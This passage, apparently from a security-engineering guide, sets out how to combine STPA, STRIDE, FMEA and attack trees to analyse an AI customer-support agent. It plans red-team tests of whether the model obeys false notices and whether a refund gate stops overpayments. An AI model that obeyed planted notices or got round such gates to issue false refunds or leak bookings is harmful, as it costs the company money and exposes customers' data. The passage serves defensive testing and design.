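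Other industries already combine hazard analysis with threat modelling. According to *strideSEA* (2025), SAHARA joins STRIDE to the car industry's hazard analysis to assess how security problems affect safety. Sahay and colleagues suggest using STRIDE threats as an input to STPA-Sec, which could reveal new loss scenarios. They demonstrate the idea on a CORAS diagram of the ballast tank but don't count how many threats it adds. *A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method* notes that only a few empirical studies have compared methods for analysing safety and security together, so the order below rests more on reasoning than on measured results.

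For the support agent, a workable order would be:

1. Agree on the losses and unsafe states. Security staff, developers and the people who answer customers should all take part.
2. Draw the control structure, then add the data flows and stores that it leaves out, including logs, backups and keys.
3. Fill in the table of unsafe actions and write loss scenarios for the most serious ones.
4. Go through STRIDE and a current catalogue, and attach each threat to the unsafe action or state that it could cause.
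5. Build attack trees for the worst outcomes, here the data leak and the false refund.
6. Use FMEA for the parts that enforce the constraints, such as the gate and the approver's screen.
7. Test whatever the team can't settle on paper.

The fourth step also checks the first. The stolen key and the copied logs fit none of the five unsafe states, so the team should add a sixth:

- H-6: Somebody can read a booking in the company's records or logs without having a right to see it. [L-2, L-4]

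With this order, a team of two or three people could complete the first three steps and a quick pass through STRIDE, then stop before building any trees. Rismani and colleagues recommend starting STPA before FMEA, because changing how the parts of a system work together is often harder than changing one part. They would assign FMEA to people who know a particular process well and STPA to people who can see the whole system.

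Testing should concentrate on questions where a different answer would change the design. A few refunds just below, at and above the amount owed, plus two requests sent at the same moment, are enough to check whether the gate blocks overpayments. The team can't work out from a diagram how often the model obeys a false notice, or how often an approver opens the booking record on a busy Friday. Measuring the first requires repeated attempts by testers who can change their wording, and measuring the second requires the planted refunds described earlier.

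Testers should receive the list of unsafe states and some freedom in how to reach them. If their only task is to make the model say something forbidden, they may never try the payment service. If they cause H-2 by a route not in any tree, the team should add the route and check whether the other tools have the same gap. The team should also record which attacks it had anticipated before the test and which of those succeeded anyway, because the two groups need different repairs.
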